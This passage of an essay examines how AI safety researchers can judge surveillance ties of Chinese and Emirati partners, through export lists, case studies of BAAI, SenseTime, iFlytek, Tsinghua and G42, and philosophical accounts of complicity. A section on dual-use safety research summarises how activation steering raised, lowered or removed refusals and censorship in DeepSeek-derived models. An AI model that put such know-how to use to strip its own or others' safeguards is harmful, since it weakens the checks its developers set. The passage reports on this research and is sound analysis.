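Commerce tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign organization at least half owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so two listed shareholders with 30 and 20 percent are enough, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). The Treasury has long used a similar test for its own sanctions.

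The rule was in force for about six weeks. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and in November 2026 Commerce extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring links the extension to the trade truce with China, under which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended limits on rare earth mineral exports (*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Majority-owned affiliates of listed companies therefore face no automatic restrictions for now, but the restrictions will return in January 2027 unless Commerce acts again.

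Even in force, the rule would be of little use for checking research institutions because it is based on share ownership, and a laboratory that a university runs jointly with a police ministry has no shareholders. Whatever happens to the rule in January, anyone checking for surveillance ties will have to trace control and joint work.

### What a listing is evidence of

A listing is a government's judgment about its own security or foreign policy, and the reason for it may have little to do with surveillance. The 1260H list is the clearest example because the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a reason for every name. SenseTime, a facial recognition company that the US government had accused of helping to repress Muslims in Xinjiang, is listed for an indirect affiliation with the state body that manages government-owned firms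 and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba and Baidu are listed for the same two reasons, so a reader could not learn about SenseTime's work for the police from the label "Chinese military company" alone.

Affiliation with that ministry is a weak test in this field. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology belongs to the ministry, a closer tie than Alibaba's, and two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement on AI safety.

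The list includes some marginal cases. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is listed because Beijing named it a "Little Giant" and a "Single Champion", two industrial distinctions. But iFlytek, a speech recognition company that the Commerce Department blacklisted over Xinjiang, does not appear in the June 2026 notice. Tsinghua is also absent, but this means little because the list is for businesses that operate in the United States, and a university in Beijing is unlikely to qualify.

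Diplomacy also affects who is listed and when. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a version of the 1260H list that omitted two Chinese memory chip makers, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The June edition restored both companies, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. Commerce announced the 2019 Xinjiang listings days before trade talks with China, as Fortune (2019) noted, and the Affiliates Rule became a concession to trade for rare earths. A listing with political timing can still be accurate, but a checker should treat it as a lead and should not take the absence of a listing as proof of a clean record.

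### Contracts, patents, papers and laboratories

Procurement notices are usually the best evidence of these ties, and far more informative than the word "affiliated", because they name a buyer, a seller and the goods. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang and Anhui had bought systems from iFlytek for collecting people's voice patterns, and that the company had set up a laboratory with the Ministry of Public Security.

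Patent applications show what a company thought worth claiming, but the claimed features may never have reached a customer. In 2021 the surveillance research firm IPVM and the BBC reported on a SenseTime patent application from July 2019 that listed being Uyghur among the attributes its software might recognize. SenseTime called the reference regrettable. The application is good evidence that the company's engineers had considered this feature, but it does not establish that any police force used it.

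Papers list author affiliations and usually name funders, so a co-author at a police college or funding from a defense program points to a working relationship. A single joint paper from 2016, however, may only reflect the work of a doctoral student who has since left. Searches should use Chinese names as well as English ones, and the checker should save a copy of each document because Chinese procurement pages often disappear.

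Many people checking a university start with the China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Alex Joske and colleagues launched it in 2019. They searched open sources, mostly in Chinese, for evidence of defense laboratories, clearances for secret work, agreements with the agency that oversees China's defense industry, and reported links to espionage. They rated each institution's risk as low, medium, high or very high.

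ASPI takes money from Australia's defense department, arms companies and the US State Department, which helped pay for the tracker. Critics such as Bob Carr, a former Australian foreign minister, have accused it of a one-sided, pro-American view of China. This funding is a reason to check the tracker's entries, which readers can do by tracing them to the Chinese documents. A bigger practical problem is that each university gets a single rating. A school of public policy and a missile guidance laboratory get the same rating if they belong to the same university, so a researcher who relies on the rating alone will treat their staff alike. Much of the research also dates from 2019, so an entry can miss newer laboratories or include ones that have since closed.

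### Grading the tie

By this point a checker may have a pile of findings about an institution with 50,000 students. Three questions help to sort them.

| | Points to a serious tie | Points to a slight one |
|---|---|---|
| How close is it? | The laboratory in the planned project itself works for the police or the military | A different department does, or a partner's partner |
| How recent is it? | The contract is running now | It ended years ago, and someone can show that it did |
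| How relevant is it? | The planned work would improve what the police or the military use | The planned work is of no use to them |

The closeness of an institution's surveillance ties often doesn't match the relevance of its research to surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York advocacy group, objects to medical imaging research that Stanford carried out with a Shanghai AI institute using US federal money. The institute's ties are close, since it has partnerships with China's Ministry of Public Security, iFlytek and SenseTime. The relevance of the research is harder to judge. The group argues that the techniques could extend from medical diagnosis to identifying people on a large scale, but this is true of much image research. The objection would be stronger if it identified a particular method from the project and the police system that could use it.

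Relevance needs particular care in AI safety because some safety research makes systems work better. Making software harder for attackers to fool makes it safer in a hospital but also more dependable in a police camera network, whereas discussing what counts as an AI incident does not improve the cameras.

### Tsinghua University

Tsinghua has ties to the military, some of which the university has described itself. In 2018 You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua, wrote that the science and technology commission of China's top military body had entrusted the university with building an advanced laboratory for "military intelligence", by which he meant military uses of AI. ASPI's tracker rates Tsinghua as very high risk, for its defense research and for alleged involvement in cyberattacks. The cyberattack allegation is weaker, because it goes back to a 2018 report by the American security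 firm Recorded Future that someone had probed foreign networks from an internet address at Tsinghua, and an address on a campus network does not identify the person using it.

Tsinghua looks better on the lists than its record would suggest. By mid-2025 the U.S. Commerce Department had put Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, both close to the arms industry, on the Entity List, but not Tsinghua as a whole. By then it had also listed Zhipu, an AI company that grew out of Tsinghua research (Bloomberg, 2025).

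Xue Lan's policy institute has only a slight tie to military work on two of the three questions. The defense research is recent, but it happens elsewhere in the university, and talks about international governance would not help it. Cotton's objection is therefore a poor argument against hearing Xue speak. It has more force against a joint project with Tsinghua's engineers on making AI models reliable under attack, because the military laboratory also works on AI and could use the results. A Western partner in such a project should ask who else will work on it, who pays them, and whether any of them also have posts in the defense laboratories.

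### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. It has also hosted foreign safety researchers, including Max Tegmark at its June 2024 conference.

Commerce put BAAI on the Entity List on 25 March 2025. The stated reason was that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, US-origin items in support of China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The rule describes both organizations in the same sentence, so it is unclear which is supposed to have worked on models and which on chips. Their listed addresses are on the same floor of the same building in Beijing, which suggests a connection. Commerce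 published no contract, project or date.

BAAI immediately protested the listing, calling it a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and describing itself as a private non-profit, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). That description omits the city government's role in founding it. Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), published in the state-owned China Daily, reports two further points in BAAI's defense: its research is open to the public, and it has taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety.

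That second point is an example of what critics of engagement fear, because an institution accused of military work answered by pointing to its foreign safety partners. The answer is poor, since an institute can discuss AI risks with foreigners while building models for the army. Openness is more relevant, but it covers only the work that BAAI chooses to publish.

An outsider cannot determine whether BAAI's critics or its defenders are right. Five departments have access to intelligence that both sides lack, and at least a majority of those voting found the case sufficient, but they applied a low standard. A foreign institute can reasonably treat the military tie as probable, close and recent, and avoid any project that would improve BAAI's models. Attending its conference raises fewer difficulties. The law largely decides the matter for research, because sending BAAI any item subject to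 US export rules requires a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. The requirement also covers some goods made outside the United States with American technology, so a laboratory in London or Montreal also needs legal advice before sending equipment.

Tegmark spoke at the conference nine months before the listing, so a search of the Entity List at the time would have found nothing on his host.

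### SenseTime and iFlytek

In October 2019 Commerce added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty of them were police bodies in the region, and the other eight were companies, including SenseTime and iFlytek. The reason concerned human rights, which makes these listings far more useful for judging surveillance ties than the 1260H entry for SenseTime. Fortune (2021) reports Commerce as charging that Chinese public security agencies had used SenseTime's facial recognition in a campaign of mass detention and surveillance. (The magazine also describes the Entity List as imposing import bans, when it restricts exports, so it pays to read the official notice.)

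SenseTime said it was deeply disappointed and was developing a code of ethics for its AI. Megvii, a rival that Commerce listed the same day, was more specific, saying that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. If these figures are right, they help show how recent the tie was, but they are a poor measure of how serious it was, since a contract that is small for a large company can still put a whole town under surveillance.

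In December 2021 the US government also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, but it did not put the company on the SDN List, so an American university could still legally talk to SenseTime or take its money.

### How MIT reviewed the two companies

MIT was taking money from both SenseTime and iFlytek. The MIT–SenseTime Alliance on Artificial Intelligence funded several research projects, and iFlytek had announced a five-year partnership with MIT's AI researchers in 2018, according to NBC Boston. Reuters' *Risky partner* (2019), published four months before the listings, found no evidence that the American universities iFlytek funded had directly helped create its technology, or that their work was meant for Xinjiang. By then MIT had announced that it would cut ties with the telecom companies Huawei and ZTE.

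After the listings, MIT said it would review all its relationships with organizations on the Entity List and "modify any interactions, as necessary", as Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019) reported. In February 2020, MIT ended the iFlytek collaboration after examining an upcoming project under tighter guidelines on foreign funding. It did not explain the decision. Maria Zuber, its vice president for research, told Wired only that MIT took concerns about national security, economic security and human rights very seriously (The Washington Times, 2020).

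MIT went further than the export rules required. Those rules restrict what Americans send to a listed company, but in this partnership the money came from iFlytek. MIT's review began with the legal list, but the university based its decision on its own judgment.

MIT's decision about SenseTime is less clear. Press reports from October 2019 say that MIT was reviewing its alliance with the company, and those on the February decision concern iFlytek. An outsider cannot tell whether MIT saw a difference between the two companies or simply had an iFlytek project due for approval that winter.

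MIT described its procedure more fully in 2021, while answering a critic of its work with a research institute in Shenzhen. Staff first check whether a proposed engagement with a Chinese organization or funder complies with US law. Committees of senior administrators then weigh the risks to national security, economic competitiveness, and civil and human rights. This order is right, since there is no point in debating the ethics of something illegal. MIT (2021) says that it has turned down some projects, modified others and approved the rest. But it gave no reasons in the iFlytek case, so other universities could not learn which facts had mattered, and iFlytek could not learn what it would have to change.

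### G42 in the United Arab Emirates

The same check works outside China, though the lists are even less useful there. G42 is an AI group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 was one of the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

The 1260H list covers only Chinese companies, so G42 could not be on it, but the Entity List has no such limit. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42, citing its dealings with Chinese companies such as Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing and said it was cutting its Chinese ties, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) includes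 other Emirati organizations among 80 additions to the Entity List. Commerce instead approved sales of advanced American chips to G42 in November 2025.

This argument in Washington was about China and hardly touched on surveillance by the Emirati state, which a checker concerned with human rights would look for first. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials regarded ToTok, a popular messaging app, as a spying tool of the Emirati government, and the Associated Press then found corporate records linking the app to G42. ToTok's makers denied the charge. G42 also has a subsidiary, Presight, that sells data analysis to governments, including for policing.

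Someone planning joint safety tests with G42 should therefore ask which subsidiary would take part. The ToTok reports are several years old and the app's makers dispute them, but Presight's business is current. A project with the G42 team that builds language models would be indirectly connected to that business, while a project on recognizing people in video could contribute directly to it.

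## When dealing with a repressive institution is complicity

Knowing that an institution builds tools for the police does not settle whether a foreigner who works with it does anything wrong. Most people would condemn an engineer who installs cameras for a political police force, but few would condemn a scientist who once sat next to that engineer at a conference dinner. Philosophers of complicity try to explain the difference. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else, whom philosophers call the principal.

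### Joining in and making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, thinks people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference I make". *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, by Pauer-Studer, quotes this as his Complicity Principle. Taking part requires intending to do one's share of something the group does together. For example, if one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic they are having together, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic.

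Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, applied this to the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending harsh interrogation after the attacks of 2001. He thought that much of the abuse would probably have happened without the lawyers, and that some of it may have happened before they wrote the memos, but he argued that they could still be accomplices.

Kutz's example of Miriam is closer to scientific engagement. Miriam is a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the funder's project, so she takes part in that project whatever she tells herself. By the same test, a Western scientist who works on a face recognition project funded by China's police ministry takes part in police work. But a scientist who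 co-signs a text on AI risk takes part in producing that text, and her signature would make sense even if her co-signer's university had no surveillance laboratory.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people easily believe a harmless story about their jobs. She asks instead whether the story is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution that gives the person a professional role. This matters for a foreigner who accepts a part-time chair at a Chinese university, because the post ties her to the university's aims much more closely than a signature would.

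The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that nobody is complicit without making a difference. On his account, principals do the wrong themselves, while accomplices make a difference by affecting what principals do. Someone who hires a killer causes a death without being the killer. Help can count even if the principal could have managed without it. For example, a burglar who uses borrowed tools has been helped, even if he would have got in anyway. But help that has no effect on the principal is only a failed attempt at complicity, though it may be wrong in some other way.

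Gardner's account helps us judge an excuse that researchers often give, that Chinese engineers would have done the work anyway. He compares it to an arms dealer's claim that someone else would have sold the weapons. That claim would defend the dealer only if he had sold his own weapons to prevent the other sales, which he plainly did not. Similarly, a Western researcher could use the excuse if she joined a project in order to keep ethnic labels out of its training data, but not if she joined for access to the data, even if a rival would have taken her place.

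Kutz's and Gardner's views are closer than their slogans, because Kutz accepts that an accomplice must at least be able to make a difference. He would count someone as an accomplice for giving a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. Gardner would do so only if the spare tools actually helped or encouraged the burglar. A scientist deciding whether to join a project can't know whether the police will ever use the results, so she needs a test she can apply before she joins.

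### Lepora and Goodin's formula

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, offers such a test. Its threshold is low. A person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another's wrong and knows, or culpably fails to know, that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. She need not join in. Lepora and Goodin fault Kutz for blurring the distinction between contributing and joining in, and give the example of a householder who donates to a Scout troop's project without joining the troop. On their account, a Western laboratory that knowingly sends useful code to a police institute could therefore be complicit without taking part in the institute's work.

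A contribution that might have mattered is enough for complicity. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a backup assassin who never has to fire because the first shot kills. She is complicit because her shot would have been needed if the first gun had jammed.

How much blame an accomplice deserves depends, according to Lepora and Goodin, on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far she shares the principal's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes the formula as an equation:

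CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is blameworthiness for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. The result is "pro tanto" blame, meaning blame for the complicity alone, before considering any good the act did.

The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how wicked the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. A critic who wants to use the formula against a Chinese university must therefore name a wrong the university contributes to, such as the detention of people for their religion, and not just call the university an arm of an authoritarian state.

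The table applies the factors to two cases. In the first, a Western scientist co-signs a text on AI risk with staff of a university that also does surveillance research. In the second, she co-develops a method with them that the university could use for surveillance, such as a better way to recognize people in low-quality video.

| Factor | What it measures | Co-signing | Co-authoring |
|---|---|---|---|
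| Badness | How bad the principal's wrong is | Very bad, if the research helps police detain people for their religion | The same |
| Responsibility: voluntariness | Whether the person acted freely | She did | She did |
| Responsibility: knowledge | Whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the act was wrong | She can find out about the surveillance research, but can hardly foresee contributing to it | Someone in her field can foresee the use |
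| Contribution: centrality | The share of likely routes to the wrong that need her act | Almost none | Some |
| Contribution: proximity | How few choices and chances remain between her act and the wrong | Very many remain | Fewer, though the police must still adopt the method |
| Contribution: irreversibility | Whether the act locks in what follows | She can withdraw her name | Nobody can take back a published method |
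| Contribution: timing | Whether the act comes before, during or after the wrong | It cannot affect past surveillance but might help it continue | It could improve later systems |
| Contribution: planning role | Whether she helped to plan the wrong | No | No, unless she helped to plan the police use |
| Contribution: responsiveness | Whether she adjusts her conduct to help the plan succeed | No | Only if she goes on fixing the code for police users |
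| Shared purpose | How far she wants what the principal wants | Not at all | Usually not at all |

Lepora and Goodin define only one factor, centrality, by a calculation. They list the ways the wrong could come about, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the act is necessary. For example, there might be a 50 percent chance that the police will use the university's older method, a 30 percent chance that they will buy a commercial product, and a 20 percent chance that they will use the co-authored method. Only the last route requires the Western scientist's work, so its centrality is 0.2.

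The example's other numbers are also invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. Responsibility is 0.9 and badness is 0.8 in both cases, shared purpose is zero, and centrality stands for the whole contribution. With a contribution of 0.2, co-authoring scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.144. If the signature's contribution is 0.01, co-signing scores 0.0072, one twentieth as much. Nobody should quote that ratio as a finding, because it comes entirely from a guess about contribution. But co-authoring will score as worse on any plausible guess.

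The formula's purpose term gives odd results. If the signer shared the police's aims to a degree of 0.1, her score would rise from 0.0072 to 0.0972, more than thirteen times as high, even though she had still only signed. The term would add the same 0.09 whether the police were jailing believers or issuing parking fines, because it leaves out badness. It also seems to blame people who approve of a wrong without contributing to it, whom Lepora and Goodin do not regard as accomplices. They can avoid that result because responsibility requires knowledge of one's contribution, which someone who contributes nothing cannot have. The missing badness factor is harder to explain, and their own verbal statement of the formula does not require leaving it out.

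*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, calls the book's framework "a bit clunky" but a real help to people thinking through a predicament. The framework is most useful as a list of questions. A safety team could use the rows on irreversibility and responsiveness to change a project, for example by holding back code or refusing later requests from police users.

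### How a signature could contribute

Lepora and Goodin call keeping company with a wrongdoer "consorting". It becomes complicity only if it helps or encourages the wrong. A co-signed text could do that by making the university more respectable, which would help its surveillance laboratory recruit staff or win grants. In that case, the charge of complicity depends partly on the claim that engagement raises the university's standing, so it needs the same evidence that some audience has changed its mind about the university.

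Someone can be complicit without having acted wrongly overall. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving Jews, and Lepora and Goodin think such a contribution can be the best choice in a bad situation. They want the accomplice to admit the contribution and defend it. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven treatments, and concludes that complicit doctors owe some moral response. They could challenge the practice, reduce their own part in it, or at least declare and justify that part while raising their concerns. A Western co-author could similarly publish who funded the work and what uses she had refused to support.

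### Whether taint adds anything

Some critics would still object to a signature that contributed nothing. Gardner begins his paper with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Gardner could not see how a wrong could come through someone who made no difference to it. Other philosophers think a moral problem remains even then, which they call taint. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes an accomplice who is responsible for the outcome of a wrong from one who is tainted by the principal's wrong.

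Kwame Anthony Appiah wrote the essay *Racism and Moral Pollution* in the 1980s, when American universities were debating whether to sell their shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Selling shares passes them to another buyer and may change nothing in South Africa. Appiah distinguished responsibility for a wrong from taint, and accepted that a connection to other people's evil can affect someone's moral integrity even if that person is not to blame for it. *Moral Taint* (2006), by Marina Oshana, describes taint as damage to a person's moral character that can come from association as well as from the person's own acts.

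If association alone were enough to taint someone, the taint would spread absurdly far. A police laboratory would taint its university, the university would taint the Western co-signer, and the co-signer would taint everyone who later signed anything with her. Anyone who argues that association taints therefore needs to explain where the taint stops.

In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), Claudia Card took up Primo Levi's idea of a gray zone, where victims of an evil become involved in inflicting it on others. She warned outsiders not to judge such people as they would judge free agents. A Chinese scientist under pressure to accept a police project may be near this zone, though most face nothing like the danger Levi described. A Western visitor who can fly home is nowhere near it and cannot use the same excuse. But Card's warning also gives her less reason to think that contact with a Chinese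 colleague under such pressure would taint her.

Suppose a signature has no causal effect and the signer shares none of the university's bad purposes. Signing might still make her complicit because of what the act means. Saluting a flag, for example, conventionally expresses respect for the state it represents, whatever the person saluting privately thinks. But co-signing a text expresses agreement with the text, not approval of the other signers, and a signer who worries that readers will infer approval can disclaim it in print. If readers change their opinions anyway, that is an effect of the signature, which the causal accounts already cover. Meaning alone therefore adds little in this case, though it would add more if the university gave her a medal.

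Insult is a better candidate for what could be wrong with signing. If police used a system from this university to find a Uyghur exile's brother, she might later read a list of eminent scientists who signed alongside the university's president. Her opinion of the university would not change and the police would gain nothing, but she may reasonably feel that the signers treated what happened to her brother as unimportant. The signers themselves would have wronged her, and explaining why requires no theory of contamination. Gardner leaves room for this, since he allows that associating with wrongdoers could be a wrong in its own right.

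The seriousness of the insult depends on the partner and the occasion. Signing beside the head of the surveillance laboratory at a gala would be far more insulting than attending a technical workshop with a policy scholar from another department. Signers can reduce the insult by speaking about the abuses on other occasions, or by asking victims' groups beforehand what they would find intolerable. Victims may disagree with one another, and an insult can be worth giving if the meeting makes a catastrophe less likely. But the exile objects to the insult itself, so a signer can't answer that objection by saying that nobody was harmed.

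The third candidate is integrity, as Bernard Williams used the term in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, a more zealous researcher will take the job and advance the weapons faster. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian ignored George's relation to his own deepest commitments and treated him as only a channel for good and bad results.

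A scientist whose life has been shaped by opposition to police states can rightly appeal to integrity, as George does, and colleagues should not press her to sign. But her reason gives her no ground for blaming those who do, and it can't support a general rule against engagement. Another scientist may have spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and refusing to talk to Chinese counterparts would betray that commitment.

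Of the three candidates, insult is the strongest ground for criticizing a harmless signature. What people call taint is mostly a mixture of insult, personal integrity and suspicion that the association has some effect after all.

### Safety research that also helps censors

Co-authored safety research might itself be useful for repression, a concern that signatures don't raise. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The same method can train a model to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas or to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

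Some developers of these methods have acknowledged that they can be misused. In their 2022 paper on training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that models which follow instructions better are also easier to misuse. Later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. A censor could use the same method by changing only the principles. Bai and colleagues called the method dual-use because it makes both safe and harmful systems easier to train.

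Chinese rules give developers a reason to use such methods. Regulations from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024, a national standards committee issued technical requirements for developers to test their models on two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set had to include questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

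In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Hannah Cyberey and David Evans of the University of Virginia looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to refusing or complying. They could increase or reduce refusals by adding or subtracting these directions. In models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, they found another direction that suppresses the model's visible reasoning before it answers. Subtracting it removed some of the censorship. They also use the word "censorship" for safety refusals. Safety researchers will object to this usage, but the mechanism described in the paper is the same whether a model is refusing to discuss a weapon or a massacre.

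Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered this worry in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022). He argued that companies' decisions about what chatbots may say are separate from the problem of keeping control of very capable systems. People who disagree bitterly about the first can agree that they don't want AI to kill everyone. This is a good reply to the accusation that alignment researchers want censorship, because it shows that they do not share the censor's purpose. But Lepora and Goodin do not require a shared purpose for complicity, so a researcher who foresees that their work will be used for censorship still has to justify contributing to it.

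A better defense for her is that her contribution is small, since the basic methods have been public for years and Chinese companies already train their models to satisfy the censors. The same techniques can also undo censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. That helps people who can run the altered model, but it does little for users in China who reach a chatbot through a company's app.

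Some kinds of safety research are much more useful to a censor than others. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen are of almost no use. Research on honesty may even hinder censorship, since honest answers can reveal facts a government wants hidden. Research on stopping users from bypassing a model's rules carries the most risk, because Chinese users also try to bypass censorship by rephrasing their questions. A Western laboratory could reasonably publish papers on this last subject and still decline to help a Chinese company apply the results to its chatbot. Direct help would contribute more directly to censorship than a public paper would, and the company would find it harder to get elsewhere.

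### Yves Moreau and the DNA papers

Geneticists have long argued over research that could serve the police. Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at KU Leuven in Belgium, has spent years pressing journals about DNA studies of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other Chinese minorities. Many of these studies measure how common certain genetic markers are in a population. Forensic laboratories use these frequencies to estimate how likely two people's DNA is to match by chance, and some markers suggest a person's ethnic origin.

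Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Under those conditions, a researcher with police colleagues could not safely assume that a Uyghur who gave blood had felt free to refuse.

In *Crack down on genomic surveillance*, a comment in Nature in December 2019, Moreau described a survey of 529 papers on the forensic genetics of Chinese populations, published between 2011 and 2018. Relative to their numbers, Uyghurs and Tibetans appeared 30 to 40 times as often as the Han majority. About half of the papers had an author from the police, the military or the judiciary. The analysis was his own and unpublished, and a per-person count will always make small groups look over-studied, because a useful sample has a minimum size. But editors could see a police affiliation on the first page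 of a paper, and they published these papers anyway.

Retractions followed slowly. In 2021 the journal Human Genetics retracted a 2017 study of Y-chromosome data from almost 38,000 men in China, after questions about ethics approval and consent. The study's authors included a statistician at the University of Cologne. The same year, Moreau wrote to Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine, a Wiley journal, about a group of its papers. Eight members of its editorial board resigned over how it handled the matter. In February 2024 the journal retracted 18 papers, including a study of 120 Tibetans in Lhasa. Other journals have also retracted papers, so these 19 retractions are a minimum for the whole campaign.

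The editors' grounds were narrower than Moreau's. In its notices, Wiley cited inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research in the papers, and said the documents lacked the detail to settle the concerns. It did not find that the researchers had helped the police persecute anyone. Inadequate consent documents were a sensible basis for a journal to act on, because an editor can demand a consent form but cannot investigate a police database.

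The case involves two wrongs. The first is taking DNA from people who could not freely refuse. Whoever collected the blood did this directly, and a foreign co-author who analyzed the data contributed to a study that depended on it. The second is using the results to track or sort people, and the co-author's contribution to that is more remote and harder to establish. Retraction addresses the first wrong but does almost nothing about the second, because the police keep their data and anyone can still read a retracted paper. However, a Chinese researcher who needs foreign publications for promotion may now be more reluctant to work with the police.

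A defender of the research can reply that population figures also protect the innocent. If a marker is common among Tibetans but the police assume it is rare, a Tibetan suspect may look guilty because of a chance match. This benefit is real where courts are fair and samples are voluntary, but it is weak support for collecting blood from people who are afraid to refuse and never asked for the added accuracy.

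The case of Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist, shows how hard it can be to judge what a scientist should have known. The New York Times reported in February 2019 that researchers at the Chinese police ministry's forensic institute had compared Uyghur DNA with samples Kidd had provided from other populations. One of the ministry's scientists had spent 11 months in his laboratory. Kidd said he believed his Chinese colleagues followed the usual rules on consent. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this defense depends on whether he could and should have found out, and he knew at least that his visitor worked for the police. In 2014 a Western scientist might have assumed this was an ordinary exchange between forensic experts, but after the reports from Xinjiang nobody in the field could assume that without checking.

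AI researchers can apply the editors' test to their own joint projects. A paper on making face recognition more reliable may use police camera images of people who never agreed to take part. A Western co-author who asks where the images came from and gets no clear answer has a reason to withdraw, without first having to judge what the police might do with the method.

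## Inviting individual scientists rather than institutions

Organizers who have doubts about a university often invite one of its scientists without involving the university. Similarly, people taking part in an institutional boycott refuse to deal with an organization but remain open to contact with its individual members. Both practices are based on the assumption that a scientist can be separated from her employer.

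The moral argument for judging scientists separately from their institutions is good. A policy scholar at Tsinghua did not sign the contract for the university's military AI laboratory, cannot cancel it and contributes nothing to the laboratory's work, so by Lepora and Goodin's test she is not complicit in that work. Tsinghua also employed Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who in 2018 published an essay attacking Xi Jinping's removal of the limit on presidential terms. The university suspended him in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020, after police had detained him for several days. A foreign university that refused to deal with anyone at Tsinghua would have shut him out too.

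The argument weakens as a person's authority grows. A university president is responsible for the university's contracts, because approving or stopping them is part of the job. Zeng Yi is the dean of Beijing-AISI, so nobody can plausibly invite him and claim to have nothing to do with the institute. A scientist who personally works on a police project is responsible for that work, whoever sends the invitation.

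### Why the employer is hard to leave out

Organizers usually want the affiliation as well as the person. They would have much less reason to invite Xue Lan to discuss Chinese policy if he had no official posts, and audiences use a speaker's affiliation to decide how seriously to take them.

The employer may also control whether the scientist comes and what she says. Public universities in China approve their staff's official trips abroad, and many public employers keep their employees' passports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A year later, according to Reuters, Chinese regulators barred two executives of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country while reviewing its sale to Meta. Control over what scientists say is harder to see from outside. According to notices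 CNN found on two Chinese university websites in April 2020, papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed central government approval before publication. AI safety is a less sensitive subject, but a foreign host can't assume that no official has read a talk beforehand just because it is given "in a personal capacity".

The scientist also bears most of the risk if something goes wrong. If a Chinese speaker criticizes her government in London, her host may get bad press, while she may lose her job or passport. An official delegate reading an approved text is much safer. If organizers insist that a guest speak only for herself because this looks better to their critics, they may be asking her to give up that protection.

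### What the academic boycott debate adds

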